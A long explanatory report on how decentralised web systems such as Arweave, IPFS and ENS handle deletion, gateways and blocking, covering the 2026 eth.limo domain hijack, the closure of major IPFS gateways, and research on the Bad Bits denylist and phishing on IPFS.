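Suppose Tern, the invented customs agent, puts a sample form on Arweave that includes a customer's name and home address, and the customer later withdraws consent. The firm behind Tern is clearly a data controller. It can publish a corrected form and point its name to it, but the original stays at the old ID. In draft guidance from April 2025, European data protection regulators said that technical impossibility doesn't excuse a failure to comply, and advised against putting personal data on a blockchain where that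 would conflict with the law. The firm could have encrypted the form before uploading it and later destroyed the key, but that wouldn't work for a page the public is supposed to read.

It is less clear whether a miner who has never looked at the form is also a controller. Arweave leaves that risk with miners, telling them they are responsible for complying with the GDPR and other laws where they live and should consider getting legal advice.

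Arweave generally deals with legal duties to delete content by letting each operator decide what to store and serve. This gives its operators an advantage over those on some other blockchains. Schneier on Security's *Illegal Content and the Blockchain*, an essay about Bitcoin, describes a hypothetical in which China forces miners offline for processing blocks that contain banned religious texts. Bitcoin's miners all build on the same blocks, so they can't easily reject one old item and keep mining. An Arweave miner can comply with local law by deleting the item and still continue mining.

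The reply helps Tern's customer much less, since they would have to persuade or compel every miner with a copy to delete it, possibly in many countries. AR.IO's *Content Moderation* calls complete removal "a practical impossibility". This is a prediction about how operators will behave, because the protocol wouldn't stop them all from deleting the same file.

The accuracy of the forecast depends on what the file contains. If one government bans a newspaper article, miners elsewhere have no legal reason to drop it, and Arweave may protect it very well. Images of child abuse are illegal almost everywhere, and a miner who knowingly keeps them risks prison for a tiny fraction of a cent in rewards. Personal data falls in between, because a miner in the EU may have to erase it, while one outside the EU may have no such duty and may never learn that anyone objected.

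## What stands between these networks and an ordinary browser?

Most browsers can't look up a .eth name or fetch a file from IPFS or Arweave. Their users need a gateway, which has an ordinary domain name and runs on rented servers, so it brings back much of the dependence that ENS and IPFS aim to remove. In April 2026 an impostor controlled the domain of eth.limo, a free gateway for ENS names, for about five and a half hours. Five months later, the team that ran the main public IPFS gateways stopped work after losing its funding. Newer software does the gateway's job inside the visitor's browser, but the browser usually still has to download that software from an ordinary website.

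### A visit to example.eth.limo

A visitor who wants to see example.eth adds .limo and opens example.eth.limo. The service has worked this way since August 2021. According to eth.limo's *Everything you've wanted to know*, it handles 2.5 to 3 million requests a day for tens of thousands of ENS sites. A visit goes like this:

1. The visitor's DNS resolver learns from the .limo registry where eth.limo's name servers are, then gets an IP address from one of them. A single wildcard record covers everything that ends in .eth.limo, so the answer is the same for every ENS name.
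2. The browser opens an encrypted connection to eth.limo's servers, which present a certificate. A wildcard certificate covers example.eth.limo but not shop.example.eth.limo, so the servers obtain further certificates on demand, after checking that the ENS name is valid.
3. The servers drop .limo from the address and query the ENS contracts, through an RPC provider, for example.eth's content hash record. They keep the answer for five minutes, so an owner's update can take that long to appear.
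4. They decode the record to find out which storage network holds the site and at what address.
5. They fetch the file from a gateway to that network, unless they already have a recent copy.
6. They send the page to the browser over the encrypted connection.

The content hash record is a string of bytes. For a file on IPFS, it typically looks like this:

```
e3 01    an IPFS address follows
01       CID version 1
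70       the data format
12 20    a SHA-256 hash, 32 bytes long
...      the 32 bytes of the hash
```

If the record began with e5 01 instead, it would hold an IPNS address, and the gateway would have to look up the current CID before fetching the content.

The IPFS software checks the file against its CID on eth.limo's gateway. The browser receives an ordinary web page and checks only that it came from a server with a valid certificate for the page's address. If the gateway's operator sent a different page, the browser would display it without a warning. The same would happen if someone else took over the domain and obtained a certificate for it.

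### The companies behind the gateway

The eth.limo team describes itself as tiny and on call around the clock. It depends on several companies, some of which have backups. The DNS engineer Bortzmeyer (2026) reports in *Détournement du nom de domaine eth.limo* that the team registered the domain through EasyDNS, a reseller for the registrar Tucows, and that Amazon runs the domain's name servers.

| What eth.limo needs | Who provides it | If the provider fails or refuses |
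|---|---|---|
| Its domain name | The .limo registry, Tucows and EasyDNS | Every eth.limo address stops working |
| Name servers | Amazon | The same, once resolvers' stored answers expire |
| Certificates | Let's Encrypt, with ZeroSSL as a backup | Browsers warn visitors away when the old certificates expire |
| Ethereum data | Alchemy and dRPC, both RPC providers | Sites fail after the five-minute copies expire |
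| Servers and delivery | Amazon and other cloud companies | The gateway goes offline |
| Files | Whoever holds them on IPFS, Arweave or another network | The affected site doesn't load |
| Money | Grants, including from the Ethereum Foundation and ENS DAO | The team may have to close the service |

The backups came from experience with an earlier version of the gateway, which used a single certificate authority and had no second RPC provider. The newer design still has no backup for the domain name, because the name is part of every link people have shared.

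The cloud companies also receive complaints, because some people use ENS sites for phishing and malware. The eth.limo team has had to explain to its cloud providers that it doesn't host those sites, and a provider that didn't accept the explanation could close the account. The gateway also uses a shared list of malicious IPFS content to decide what to block.

Another gateway, eth.link, temporarily lost its domain in 2022 without any attack. The registrant, former Ethereum Foundation researcher Virgil Griffith, was in a US prison and couldn't renew it. A company acquired the domain after it expired, and ENS's developers needed a federal court injunction to get it back.

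### How an impostor took over eth.limo

On 17 April 2026, someone posing as a member of the eth.limo team persuaded EasyDNS to give them access to the team's account, which controlled the domain's settings at the registry. The table combines the times from eth.limo's post-mortem (2026), converted to UTC, with those Bortzmeyer found in a database of past DNS answers.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
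| 17 April, 23:07 | The impostor gains access to the EasyDNS account |
| 18 April, 06:23 | The impostor replaces eth.limo's name servers with Cloudflare's |
| 06:31 | The database first records the change |
| 07:36 | The database first records a false IP address for eth.limo |
| 07:57 | The impostor switches to name servers at Namecheap, another hosting company |
| 11:49 | EasyDNS gives the team its account back and reverses the changes |
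| 11:59 | The database records the Namecheap servers for the last time |

The impostor waited more than seven hours before changing anything. The first change came at 02:23 US Eastern time, and automated alerts woke the team. They warned users publicly and contacted Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, whose personal site many people open through eth.limo. Then they had to get EasyDNS to restore their access, which took until 07:49.

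The false address led to a server at Namecheap. Bortzmeyer opened it two days later and found a convincing copy of the real site, except that it had no encrypted version. On a gateway that people use for financial applications, a thief could use such a copy to get visitors to approve a payment. Domain Name Wire's *Ethereum Name Service resolver temporarily hijacked* (2026) described the incident as one of a continuing series of attempts to take over cryptocurrency projects' domains by deceiving people.

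DNSSEC, which lets resolvers check signatures on DNS answers, kept many visitors away from the copy. The .limo registry publishes a DS record, which is a fingerprint of eth.limo's signing key. The impostor's name servers didn't have that key, so they couldn't produce signatures that matched the fingerprint. Resolvers that check signatures returned an error instead of the false address, but visitors who used other resolvers could still receive that address.

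The team and Bortzmeyer explain this protection differently. The team credited copies of the DS record that resolvers had stored before the attack. If the impostor had deleted the original, those copies would have expired and the protection would have ended. In *Hijacking of eth.limo*, a message to DNS operators, Bortzmeyer (2026) wrote that the original never changed; the hijacker could have changed it "but he forgot". Nobody seems to have saved a full test of the domain's signatures during the attack. An unchanged record fits the outcome better, though, because otherwise the errors would probably have stopped at some point during those five hours.

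The team initially knew of no harm to users. On 20 April it added that public logs contained no new certificate for eth.limo or for tornadocash.eth.limo, the gateway's address for the Tornado Cash site. Without a certificate, the impostor couldn't make an encrypted connection that browsers would accept. Browsers that had visited eth.limo before would also have refused an unencrypted connection, because the site had set them to require encryption.

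Bortzmeyer thought the impostor could have requested a certificate but apparently hadn't. The logs can't show whether the impostor tried, because they list only the certificates that authorities issued, not the requests they refused. But a request would probably have failed, because eth.limo's DNSSEC signatures were broken. Certificate authorities have had to check such signatures when they verify control of a domain since 15 March 2026, about a month before the attack.

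DNSSEC therefore turned a possible theft into an outage. The team had advertised 99.999 percent monthly uptime, which allows 26 seconds of downtime in a 30-day month. The service would normally receive about 600,000 requests in the five and a half hours the outage lasted. During that time the ENS records were intact, the files were still on IPFS, and no one had altered the Ethereum contracts.

### A court order could use the same controls

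No authority is known to have taken over eth.limo's domain, but the hijack and the way registries carry out orders suggest that one could. EasyDNS and Tucows are Canadian companies, and the .limo registry belongs to Identity Digital, the American company that also makes changes to .me records. Any of the three could carry out an order against the domain without the team's cooperation.

A registry hold would be the simplest method, but it would stop every eth.limo address from working, including the tens of thousands of sites unrelated to the order. As with t.me, the registry cannot disable a single address under the domain.

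To show a notice, an authority would replace the name servers, as the impostor did, and have the registry remove or replace the DS record, the step the impostor missed. It could then get a valid certificate, and visitors to example.eth.limo would see whatever page it chose, without a browser warning.

A registry lock, which requires extra checks before anyone changes a domain's settings, might have stopped the impostor. Bortzmeyer saw no sign that eth.limo had one or that .limo offered them. A lock wouldn't stop a lawful order, though, because the registry controls the lock.

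To block a single ENS site, a court could order the eth.limo team to stop serving that name, without affecting the others. In either case, the ENS record would still point to the same file. A visitor could open it through another gateway or suitable software if they knew to look up example.eth rather than example.eth.limo.

### Cloudflare and Shipyard leave

Cloudflare ran one of the largest public IPFS gateways from 2018. On 14 May 2024 it began sending visitors to two other gateways, ipfs.io and dweb.link. Cloudflare (2024) announced that its gateway addresses would stop connecting to IPFS on 14 August. After that date, links beginning with cloudflare-ipfs.com no longer worked, even if many nodes still held the file. A reader who recognized the CID inside the link could try it on another gateway. Publishers could correct the links on their pages, but not links they had stored in uneditable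 contracts.

Cloudflare expected the move to "increase protocol resiliency", but the change sent more of the traffic to one operator, Shipyard, which IPFS developers had formed after leaving Protocol Labs. Cloudflare kept a gateway product that serves only the sites its customers choose and, according to Cloudflare's *Troubleshooting*, doesn't support requests for arbitrary IPFS content.

Shipyard cut the cost of running the gateways by about 80 percent while traffic roughly tripled, according to Wood and Schmahmann, so the cost per request fell to around a fifteenth of what it had been. The company also had to move both gateways off Equinix Metal, a server rental service that was due to close in June 2026. Shipyard (2026) mentions Cloudflare among the new parts of the system, so the gateways that had taken over Cloudflare's visitors came to rely partly on Cloudflare to operate.

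By then Shipyard wanted people to stop using public gateways. In May 2026 it started redirecting visitors who opened ipfs.io or dweb.link links in a browser to inbrowser.link, which fetches and checks the content on the visitor's device. Shipyard's *A Post Gateway World* called public gateways "a single point of failure" and said that outside funding couldn't grow indefinitely with demand. Shipyard planned to limit requests to the old gateways gradually over the year and advised websites that loaded images through them to find alternatives.

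Protocol Labs' decision not to renew Shipyard's funding cut that plan short. When Shipyard stopped its IPFS work on 30 September, it also gave up several services that most users had never heard of:

- The bootstrap nodes are the computers that a newly installed IPFS node contacts first to join the network.
- The service at delegated-ipfs.dev searches the IPFS index for browsers and other programs that can't search it themselves.
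- The website check.ipfs.network helps publishers find out why a file won't load.
- A group of servers kept copies of shared collections, including a version of Wikipedia.

Protocol Labs owns the domains ipfs.io and dweb.link and was left to decide what would happen to them. In 2024, Cloudflare had described them as the IPFS Foundation's gateway. Anyone sending an order or a complaint would need to know which organisation controlled the domain and which ran the servers, since they might not be the same one.

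### What is still running

IPFS nodes can keep exchanging files without ipfs.io, but the condition of the shared services is unclear. In forum posts from the autumn of 2026, users describe the public gateway as retired and some of the other services as down. They could be mistaken, because a service that limits requests heavily can look closed to someone whose request fails. Until Protocol Labs or a new operator clarifies the status of these services, publishers can't count on ipfs.io or dweb.link links.

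When Shipyard announced its departure in August, programmers on Hacker News argued about how much it mattered. One insisted that IPFS wasn't shutting down and that Protocol Labs would pay individual maintainers directly instead of through Shipyard. Another, who used the software in production, asked who would run the gateways day to day and who would receive reports of security flaws, and complained that the fullest public explanation of the new arrangement was a comment in the same discussion.

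The question about security flaws also applies to eth.limo, whose operators don't rely on ipfs.io to serve files but do run Kubo, one of the programs that lost its dedicated maintainers. They had written earlier that their service "could not easily operate in its current form" without Shipyard's help. Kubo's code is public and anyone may repair it, but a prompt fix isn't guaranteed.

### Running a node at home

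A reader can avoid public gateways by installing an IPFS node. The node fetches and checks the files, then serves the page to the browser from an address on the same computer, so no outside company has to deliver it.

The node still depends on other nodes to join the network for the first time. If the default bootstrap nodes are offline, its owner has to find the address of another working node. To open a .eth name, the node also needs an outside service to look up the content hash record, unless its owner runs an Ethereum node too. Kubo users had trouble opening .eth names when Cloudflare closed the free lookup service that Kubo used by default.

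All this is a lot to ask of someone who wants to read one page.

### Checking files inside the browser

Browsers already have a feature that can do part of the node's work. A *service worker* is a script that a website installs in the visitor's browser. It can intercept requests for that website and control the responses. Developers originally used service workers for tasks such as making web applications work offline. A 2026 talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source programmers, presented their role in IPFS as a "new use of old browser capabilities".

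The experimental gateway eth.casa handles both ENS and IPFS this way. When a visitor opens example.eth.casa for the first time, its server sends a small page that installs the service worker. eth.casa describes what the worker does next:

1. It looks up example.eth's content hash record through a DNS service that can read ENS.
2. It requests the same record from Ethereum through an RPC provider and stops if the two answers differ.
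3. It fetches the site's blocks from public IPFS servers and compares every block with its CID.
4. It saves the verified files in the browser, where the visitor can open them again without a connection.

The third step improves on eth.limo because the visitor's browser would detect a substituted page. The ENS check is weaker because it compares two companies' answers without proving that either is right. One dishonest provider could only stop the page from loading, but two that gave the same false answer could choose what loads instead. In May, Shipyard was still looking for a way to make ENS answers verifiable on inbrowser.link.

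Visitors also have to trust the code that eth.casa sends them. eth.casa doesn't yet publish a fingerprint of its service worker on Ethereum, so visitors have no simple way to tell whether they received the usual version. Its developers warn about this. The developers don't host the sites, but they could send browsers a new version of the code that refused certain names, and a court could order them to. Their claim that they "CAN NOT block or censor any contents" is therefore too strong.

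The domain remains a weak point, though it matters less after the first visit. If a registry put eth.casa on hold, new visitors couldn't install the worker. Someone who had already opened example.eth.casa should still be able to use it, since browsers keep an installed worker when they can't reach the site to check for an update. A seizure that redirected the domain could do more harm, because whoever controlled the domain could get a certificate and send a replacement worker, which the visitor's browser would install automatically. This is an inference from how browsers update service workers, and there is no known case.

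Browsers also usually depend on an outside service to find files. They generally can't take part in the IPFS index as full nodes, so they use delegated routing, a web service that searches the index for them. Shipyard ran the default public one at delegated-ipfs.dev. If that service stops, the browser needs another or has to request the blocks directly from a server likely to have them.

| | eth.limo | Service worker | Home IPFS node |
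|---|---|---|---|
| Domain needed | eth.limo, on every visit | The one that delivers the code, mainly on the first visit | None, once installed |
| Who looks up the .eth name | eth.limo, through RPC providers | The browser, through DNS and RPC services | The node, through a DNS service or its owner's Ethereum node |
| Who finds the file | eth.limo's storage gateways | A routing service or public IPFS servers | The node |
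| Who checks the file | eth.limo | The visitor's browser | The node |

Cost is less of an obstacle for a service like eth.casa, because its server sends only the small starting page and visitors' devices do the rest. It runs on a free Cloudflare plan limited to 100,000 requests a day, and a plan with 10 million requests a month costs $5. But the public IPFS servers that supply the files slow down under heavy use, and somebody has to pay for them too.

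eth.casa supports sites on IPFS, including those with IPNS addresses, but not on Arweave. It also keeps copies of the sites that people visit and, as an experiment, can pass blocks from one visitor's browser to others. This helps a site stay available, but a visitor who only meant to read a page could end up distributing it. If the page is illegal in the visitor's country, distributing it could carry more legal risk than reading it through eth.limo.

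### Browsers with built-in support

Chrome, Safari, Edge and Firefox don't appear to open .eth names or IPFS addresses without extra software. eth.limo's documentation says most browsers lack this ability.

Brave, the main exception, added a built-in IPFS node in 2021. When one Hacker News commenter put photographs on an ordinary website at addresses containing their CIDs, Brave recognized the CIDs and offered to load the photographs from IPFS. If other browsers had followed, readers could have fetched the files from any holder when the original website failed. But several users in the same discussion reported that Brave had since removed IPFS support. They weren't Brave developers, so their comments are weak evidence about the details, but nobody there named a major browser that still supported IPFS.

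Brave has also offered its own lookup for .eth names. For a site stored on IPFS, such a lookup gives the browser only a CID, and a browser without an IPFS node still needs a gateway to open the page. The IPFS Companion extension can connect a browser to a node on the same computer, but it too lost its dedicated maintainers when Shipyard stopped work.

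## How well does blocking at gateways work?

When a gateway refuses to serve a file, the effect is almost the same as deletion for readers who depend on gateways and don't try another one. Two studies, published in 2024 and 2026, measured how often gateways refused files on IPFS. Only a few well-known gateways blocked much, so a reader turned away by one could usually get the file from another. The busiest gateways in the 2026 study have since closed or lost the teams that ran them.

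### The Bad Bits denylist

Protocol Labs started the main IPFS denylist, called Bad Bits, in 2021. Anyone can report a file, and a takedown team at the company reviews the report and adds an entry to the list if it agrees. Gateway operators can download the list and refuse to serve whatever is on it, but they don't have to.

The entries do not contain CIDs, because a public list of CIDs would tell readers where to find everything the operators wanted to keep from them. The team converts each CID to a standard form and publishes only a hash of it:

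```
entry = SHA-256( the CID, written in its version 1 form )
```

When a visitor requests a file, the gateway does the same calculation and searches the list for the result. If it finds a match, it returns an error. Someone who has only the list can't work back from an entry to a CID.

The hashes hide the list's entries from casual readers but not from an observer who can record much of the network's traffic. In *Guardians of the Galaxy*, the first detailed study of the list, Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2024) gathered about a billion CIDs from IPFS traffic, hashed them all, and matched 99.98 percent of the entries.

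In early 2026, the list's official page, *Bad Bits*, still named Protocol Labs' own team as the list's maintainer. The list should therefore have survived Shipyard's departure that September, because Shipyard ran the gateways and maintained software but did not review the reports. Nobody seems to have announced a new maintainer since.

The page says the content rules behind the list cover the gateways at ipfs.io and dweb.link but not other nodes or the network as a whole. The Kubo program can read denylists, but its documentation says the official version comes with none switched on. As with blocklists on Arweave, each operator decides whether to use one.

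Cloudflare made a similar distinction while it ran public gateways to IPFS and Ethereum. In its transparency reports, it described blocking, including after copyright complaints, as disabling access through its own gateway, since it couldn't delete anything from either network. Blocking at its IPFS gateway had limited reach because the gateway was "just one of many", as Cloudflare (2024) said when it handed over its IPFS traffic.

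### Mostly textbooks and academic papers

Sokoto and colleagues combined Bad Bits with phishing addresses from web security services and downloaded 368,762 of the listed files. They left out anything reported as child abuse material, so their study can't show how common it is.

| Reason for listing | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Copyright | About 88% |
| Phishing | 5.8% |
| Terrorist content | About 0.06% |

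Most of the copyright files were academic articles and textbooks. Several shadow libraries, which offer books and papers without the publishers' permission, had moved their collections to IPFS. Nearly 90 percent of the entries on Bad Bits in January 2024 dated from the previous year.

The shares in the table are partly guesses. Bad Bits doesn't record why a file is listed, so the team had to reconstruct the reasons from takedown emails, Protocol Labs' notes and outside security services. For the 53 percent of files that these sources didn't cover, the team used a language model to infer the reason from the file type and a description of the contents. The model could easily have misclassified individual files, but probably not enough of them to change the ranking.

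The researchers also studied takedown emails sent between October 2023 and January 2024. Protocol Labs accepted more than 60 percent of the emails, but most of the CIDs named in them did not reach the list, though some may still have been awaiting review. Copyright complaints contained up to eight times as many CIDs as phishing complaints, and the researchers suspected that senders often hadn't checked them. An operator that blocked every file named in the complaints would have blocked many that Protocol Labs' reviewers left off the list.

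Protocol Labs usually acted quickly once it knew about a file. Half of the CIDs it agreed to list were on the list within 24 hours. But files had been available on IPFS for an average of 713 days before they were listed, and most of that time passed before anyone complained.

A two-year delay matters much less for a textbook than for a phishing page, which may collect most of its passwords in the first few days. *Netting Phish in the IPFS Ocean* (Kastantin, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) says that Bad Bits often lists phishing pages only after the campaign has finished.

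### Two large holders, but many copies

Blocking at gateways would matter less if authorities could get the files removed from the nodes that hold them. In the 2024 study, just two nodes appeared to hold more than 60 percent of the listed files, so removal looks easy at first sight.

But fewer than one in a thousand of the files had only one holder. By January 2024, most files listed in the newer, cloud-run index had between five and ten holders. Shutting down the two largest holders would have removed many copies but probably made few files disappear.

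Some of those holders may no longer have had the files. The cloud-run index keeps a record until the holder withdraws it, so it can still list a computer months after it dropped the file. The same problem affects the figure for the largest holders. One node was listed as holding 63 percent of Bad Bits in that index, while the highest share listed for any node in the shared index, where records expire, was about 19 percent.

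### How many gateways used the list

In January 2024, Sokoto and colleagues tested 431 gateways. Each day they requested a sample of 10,000 CIDs, half listed by Bad Bits and half blocked by web security services but not listed by Bad Bits. They counted a file as blocked if the gateway returned one of the two error codes that IPFS standards reserve for this.

| Who ran the gateway | Bad Bits files blocked | Files blocked that only web security services had listed |
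|---|---|---|
| Protocol Labs | Nearly all | None |
| Large content delivery networks | About 18% | Up to 7% |
| Other public gateways | Under 20% | About 18% on average |

These percentages measure how widely operators used one voluntary list, not how they respond to court orders or direct complaints. The percentages may also be slightly low, because the team would have missed any gateway that blocked a file but returned a different error code.

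The zero in Protocol Labs' row shows a weakness in the list itself. The company's gateways blocked only what people had reported to it, even when outside security services already knew about a page. The researchers calculated that automatically importing those services' findings would have raised the number of phishing files detected by 227 percent and cut the average delay by 43 percent.

Both studies also found that publishers can sometimes get around lists of exact addresses with little effort.

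Listed files made up only 0.034 percent of the traffic between IPFS nodes, about 14,000 of 42 million CIDs a day. At one popular gateway, however, 99 percent of the observed requests were for phishing pages. Phishers need links that open in an ordinary browser, since few victims run an IPFS node.

### The search for phishing pages

Kastantin and colleagues searched for phishing pages on IPFS from September 2024 to July 2025. They collected CIDs with two monitoring nodes, which recorded requests that gateways sent to other IPFS nodes. They also took CIDs from a database of past DNS lookups, where people had used the CID as part of a gateway's address, in the form CID.gateway.com.

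The team downloaded the files and compared the structure of each web page with that of known phishing pages. When a page matched none of them but asked for a password, a person checked it. In a trial on 5,000 pages, the matching method found about 87 percent of the phishing pages and raised no false alarms.

The team found 10,489 phishing files, about 0.1 percent of the web pages collected, or 1.5 percent excluding copies of Wikipedia, which made up most of the rest. Many of the phishing files were near-copies of one another, and 69 campaigns accounted for 80 percent of them. Most imitated an email login page or another generic form.

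Bad Bits listed more of the phishing files than the researchers' criticism of it might suggest. About 42 percent of the phishing files the study found were on no other list, and general anti-phishing services had only about 3 percent, so Bad Bits must have had between 55 and 58 percent. The anti-phishing services had also found thousands of phishing files that the study missed, so no single method came close to finding them all.

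The study found 588 working gateways, only 15 of which appeared on public lists. About 86 percent of the DNS lookups for phishing pages went to the two official gateways, dweb.link and ipfs.io, although the researchers had expected criminals to favor obscure ones. A well-known address is less likely to make a victim suspicious or trigger an email filter, and blocking the whole domain would cut off many lawful files.

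A file refused by a well-known gateway could still be available through an obscure one. Every phishing file that was online at the start of the study remained available through at least one gateway until the end, even though 196 gateways began blocking files they had previously served, 569 files in all.

### What the sample could miss

The monitoring nodes probably received more than half of all requests on the network, but the team had only enough computing power to examine about 100,000 CIDs a day, less than 1 percent of the daily traffic. The total of 10,489 is therefore a minimum. Multiplying it by a hundred wouldn't give a reliable estimate, because pages requested more often were more likely to be sampled.

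The team kept only requests from gateways, so the study offers little evidence about files that people open with their own nodes. The DNS data also missed gateways that put the CID after the slash in a web address, because DNS lookups don't include that part, so the figures may understate the share of gateways that use this older form.

DNS lookups are also an imprecise measure of visits. One lookup can serve many visitors, because resolvers store the answer for a while, and a lookup can also occur without any page loading. The data included ten lookups for phishing pages at cloudflare-ipfs.com, which had stopped serving IPFS files by August 2024, probably before any of those lookups.

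### A file that outlived its publisher

Kastantin and colleagues also tested whether a file would disappear from gateways once its publisher stopped serving it:

1. They created a file of random data, which nobody else could have had, and put it on their own node.
2. They checked that their node was the only one listed as holding it.
3. They requested the file through every gateway they had found.
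4. They deleted it from their node, so that in principle no one was left to provide it.
5. They requested it through all the gateways again.

Every gateway that returned the file the first time returned it again. After the first round, the index listed 19 new holders. The researchers traced ten to known gateways and thought the other nine were probably gateways too, running their IPFS software and website on separate machines.

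The file had stayed available partly because many gateways keep a temporary copy of what they fetch, so they can serve the next visitor faster. Some also announce to the network that they have the file, as an ordinary node does after a download. A gateway without a copy can then fetch the file from one of these. The operator of a gateway that announces the file hasn't chosen to host anything, and may not know that its machine now holds one of the last copies.

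The test shows how a file can remain available without its publisher, but not how long it will last. The researchers requested the file through hundreds of gateways, and a real page that people open through only one or two would gain fewer new holders. The file was also not on any denylist, so no gateway had a reason to refuse it.

The team also found some evidence among the phishing pages that this happens outside the test. On an average day, about 32 percent of the phishing files that the official gateways returned had no listed holder. The gateways were presumably serving their own stored copies, though the team checked the gateways and the index at different times of day and may have missed holders that were online only briefly.

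A content delivery network in front of a gateway can also store copies of files. In a check of the two official gateways, nearly every phishing file they returned was already stored this way. If an operator blocks a file on its own servers but doesn't clear these copies, visitors may still receive it.

The nodes that held the phishing pages changed quickly. The team counted 152 holders on an average day and reported an average daily churn of 71 percent, using this formula:

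```
churn = 1 − (holders seen on both days ÷ holders seen on either day)
```

The 71 percent churn figure counts arrivals as well as departures. If there are 152 holders on each of two days and 68 appear on both, there are 236 different holders in total, and churn is 1 − 68/236, or 71 percent. So roughly 45 percent of the holders were still there the next day. Even so, anyone sending removal requests to individual holders would need a largely new list every day.

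### The argument for acting at the gateway

Kastantin and colleagues considered blocking phishing pages at the holders, the index or the gateways. Holders come and go too quickly for anyone to coordinate them. Filtering the index, which helps people find files, would conflict with the network's aim of resisting censorship. The researchers called gateways "the most practical choke points" because gateways stay online longer and usually have someone who handles complaints.

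They also argued that blocking at gateways does limited damage to the network. A phishing page mainly threatens people who open it in an ordinary browser. If gateways refuse to serve it, those people are safer, while anyone with an IPFS node can still fetch it.

To make blocking more effective, the researchers recommended that gateways stop announcing themselves as holders of files, keep temporary copies for a shorter time, and delete stored copies as soon as a file goes on a denylist. They also recommended that Kubo enable denylists by default and let users choose at installation whose list to trust.

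Another of their proposals would do more harm. Gateways would regularly check whether a stored file still had a genuine holder elsewhere and delete it if not. This would remove phishing pages whose publishers had disappeared, but also a news report whose only publisher had lost its server in a police raid, because counting holders doesn't distinguish the two. The researchers thought lawful users would lose little, but their tests measured only how long files stayed available, not who benefited.

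### Blocking one link or blocking a file

At first, the researchers' own results seem to undermine their case. If every phishing file stayed available somewhere, then blocking at gateways didn't remove any of them. Getting hundreds of operators to agree is close to impossible. Suppose each of the 588 gateways independently had a 99 percent chance of blocking a certain file:

```
chance that all 588 block it = 0.99^588 ≈ 0.003
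```

Even with such unusually cooperative operators, a reader who tried every gateway would almost certainly find one that still served the file.

But phishing victims click the link in an email, which names one gateway, and don't try others if that gateway refuses the page. The criminal can send new emails with a different link, but that takes work and gives email filters another chance to catch them. Since four fifths of the observed lookups went to dweb.link, prompt blocking there could have protected many people even though the page stayed on IPFS.

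But someone who wants a file, such as a student looking for a textbook or a reader looking for an article their government has banned, has a reason to copy the CID from a dead link and try it elsewhere. Blocking at a few large gateways may keep out the mildly curious, but the persistence result suggests that it won't stop a determined reader. So blocking works best against phishing, which readers don't want to find, and worst against banned books and journalism.

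How much protection blocking gives depends on its speed. The team behind the Bad Bits denylist adds half of the CIDs it accepts within a day, which is quick for manual review, but Cloudflare's software usually deals with phishing pages on Cloudflare's own hosting within an hour.

### The choke points have moved

The gateways that carried nearly all the phishing traffic observed in the April 2026 study have proved unstable, although the study's case for blocking at gateways rested partly on their stability.

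| Gateway | DNS lookups for phishing pages | Share | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| dweb.link | 67,917 | 79% | Shipyard stopped running it in September 2026 |
| w3s.link | 7,791 | 9% | Storacha, the company behind it, closed in 2026 |
| ipfs.io | 5,592 | 7% | Shipyard stopped running it in September 2026 |
| nftstorage.link | 3,765 | 4% | NFT.Storage announced in 2025 that it was winding down |
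| Five others | 666 | 1% | At least two have closed |

Many smaller gateways have shut down too. Of the 431 gateways in the 2024 study, 105 were addresses that customers had set up through Infura. According to Filecoin, all of these were due to go offline along with Infura's IPFS service.

The closures probably disrupted more phishing links than any denylist had, but they disrupted lawful links just as thoroughly. They also removed the gateways that had applied the Bad Bits denylist in full. Wood and Schmahmann left it to Protocol Labs to decide whether ipfs.io and dweb.link will run as open gateways again. If they don't, the denylist will have lost its most reliable users.

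Nobody seems to have published a measurement of where the traffic went. If it moved to the remaining small gateways, more of it now passes through operators who blocked less than a fifth of the list in 2024. Criminals may instead have gone back to ordinary web hosting, where a single complaint can remove the page. Phishing on IPFS had already risen and fallen with overall use of the network, so it may have shrunk rather than moved.

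Some visitors now fetch files with a service worker in their browser. The website that supplies the worker could put a denylist in its code, and the servers that find and send the files could refuse requests for certain CIDs. But blocking at those servers would mean filtering the routing service, which Kastantin and colleagues wanted to leave unfiltered.

Acting at gateways still makes sense when a phishing link leads to one. Every gateway needs a domain name and a server, so someone can complain to its registrar or host even if the operator ignores denylists. The researchers expected such complaints to work against short-lived gateways that criminals run themselves. Against a general gateway, this approach would be much less precise, because suspending the domain cuts off everything the gateway serves.

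### Blocking without a stated reason

Entries on the Bad Bits list don't include a reason for blocking, so operators can't tell whether a file is a phishing page, a pirated textbook or something worse. They have to block everything on the list or choose entries without this information. Choosing is especially difficult for copyright, because a use that is lawful in one country may be an infringement in another. Sokoto and colleagues suggested that the missing reasons might explain why so few operators followed the whole list, and recommended separate versions of it for different countries.

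Visitors learn no more than operators do. According to the Kubo project's page on *content blocking*, someone who requests a blocked file gets an error message but not the exact reason. Publishers may never hear about the block, because a CID doesn't identify who published the file, so the list's maintainers may have nobody to notify. If a false complaint put the page of Tern, the invented customs agent, on the list, the firm might find out only when a customer asked why the page wouldn't load.

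An early working-group draft, *Blocklist Requirements & Governance*, warned that wrongly adding a file to a popular denylist is an efficient way to censor it, and that governments and business rivals were likely to try. It compared such denylists to the lists of misconfigured email servers that were common around 2000. A server listed by mistake could be unusable for weeks because the maintainers handled appeals slowly.

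There is no good estimate of how many entries on Bad Bits are mistakes. Outsiders can't see the reason for each entry, so an auditor would have to recover the file and guess what somebody had objected to. Protocol Labs' reviewers rejected many of the CIDs they received, which suggests they weren't simply accepting every complaint, but this doesn't show how often they were wrong about the ones they accepted.

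Pressure on operators can also cause overblocking, even without a blocklist. In 2023 publishers sent copyright notices about files available through hardbin.com, a small gateway run by a programmer named Stanley. TorrentFreak's *Publishers Carpet-Bomb IPFS Gateway Operators With DMCA Notices* reports that they sent the notices to his hosting company, not to him. He closed the whole site, saying that dealing with the complaints made it "less fun to run and more like hard work". People who had used the gateway for unrelated files could no longer use it either.

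Browser warnings can be just as crude. Sokoto and colleagues found that Google Safe Browsing, a service that warns people about dangerous sites, blocked 56 entire gateways, about 95 percent of which were already offline. On the other gateways, it blocked none of the files on the denylist.

### Labels, evidence and separate lists

Kastantin and colleagues proposed adding a category and evidence, such as a screenshot of the phishing page, to each blocklist entry. An operator could then block phishing without accepting someone else's judgment about copyright, and could check a disputed entry before acting on it. Their own phishing list works this way and uses the existing format, so software that reads Bad Bits can read it too.

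Screenshots work well for phishing entries because they show the imitation directly, but they can't be used for child abuse material, which would be illegal to copy into a list. Even labelling such material carries some risk, since anyone who could match an entry to its CID would also learn what kind of file it was. The working-group draft suggested that a non-profit organisation maintain a separate list for this material and that other specialists cover phishing and copyright.

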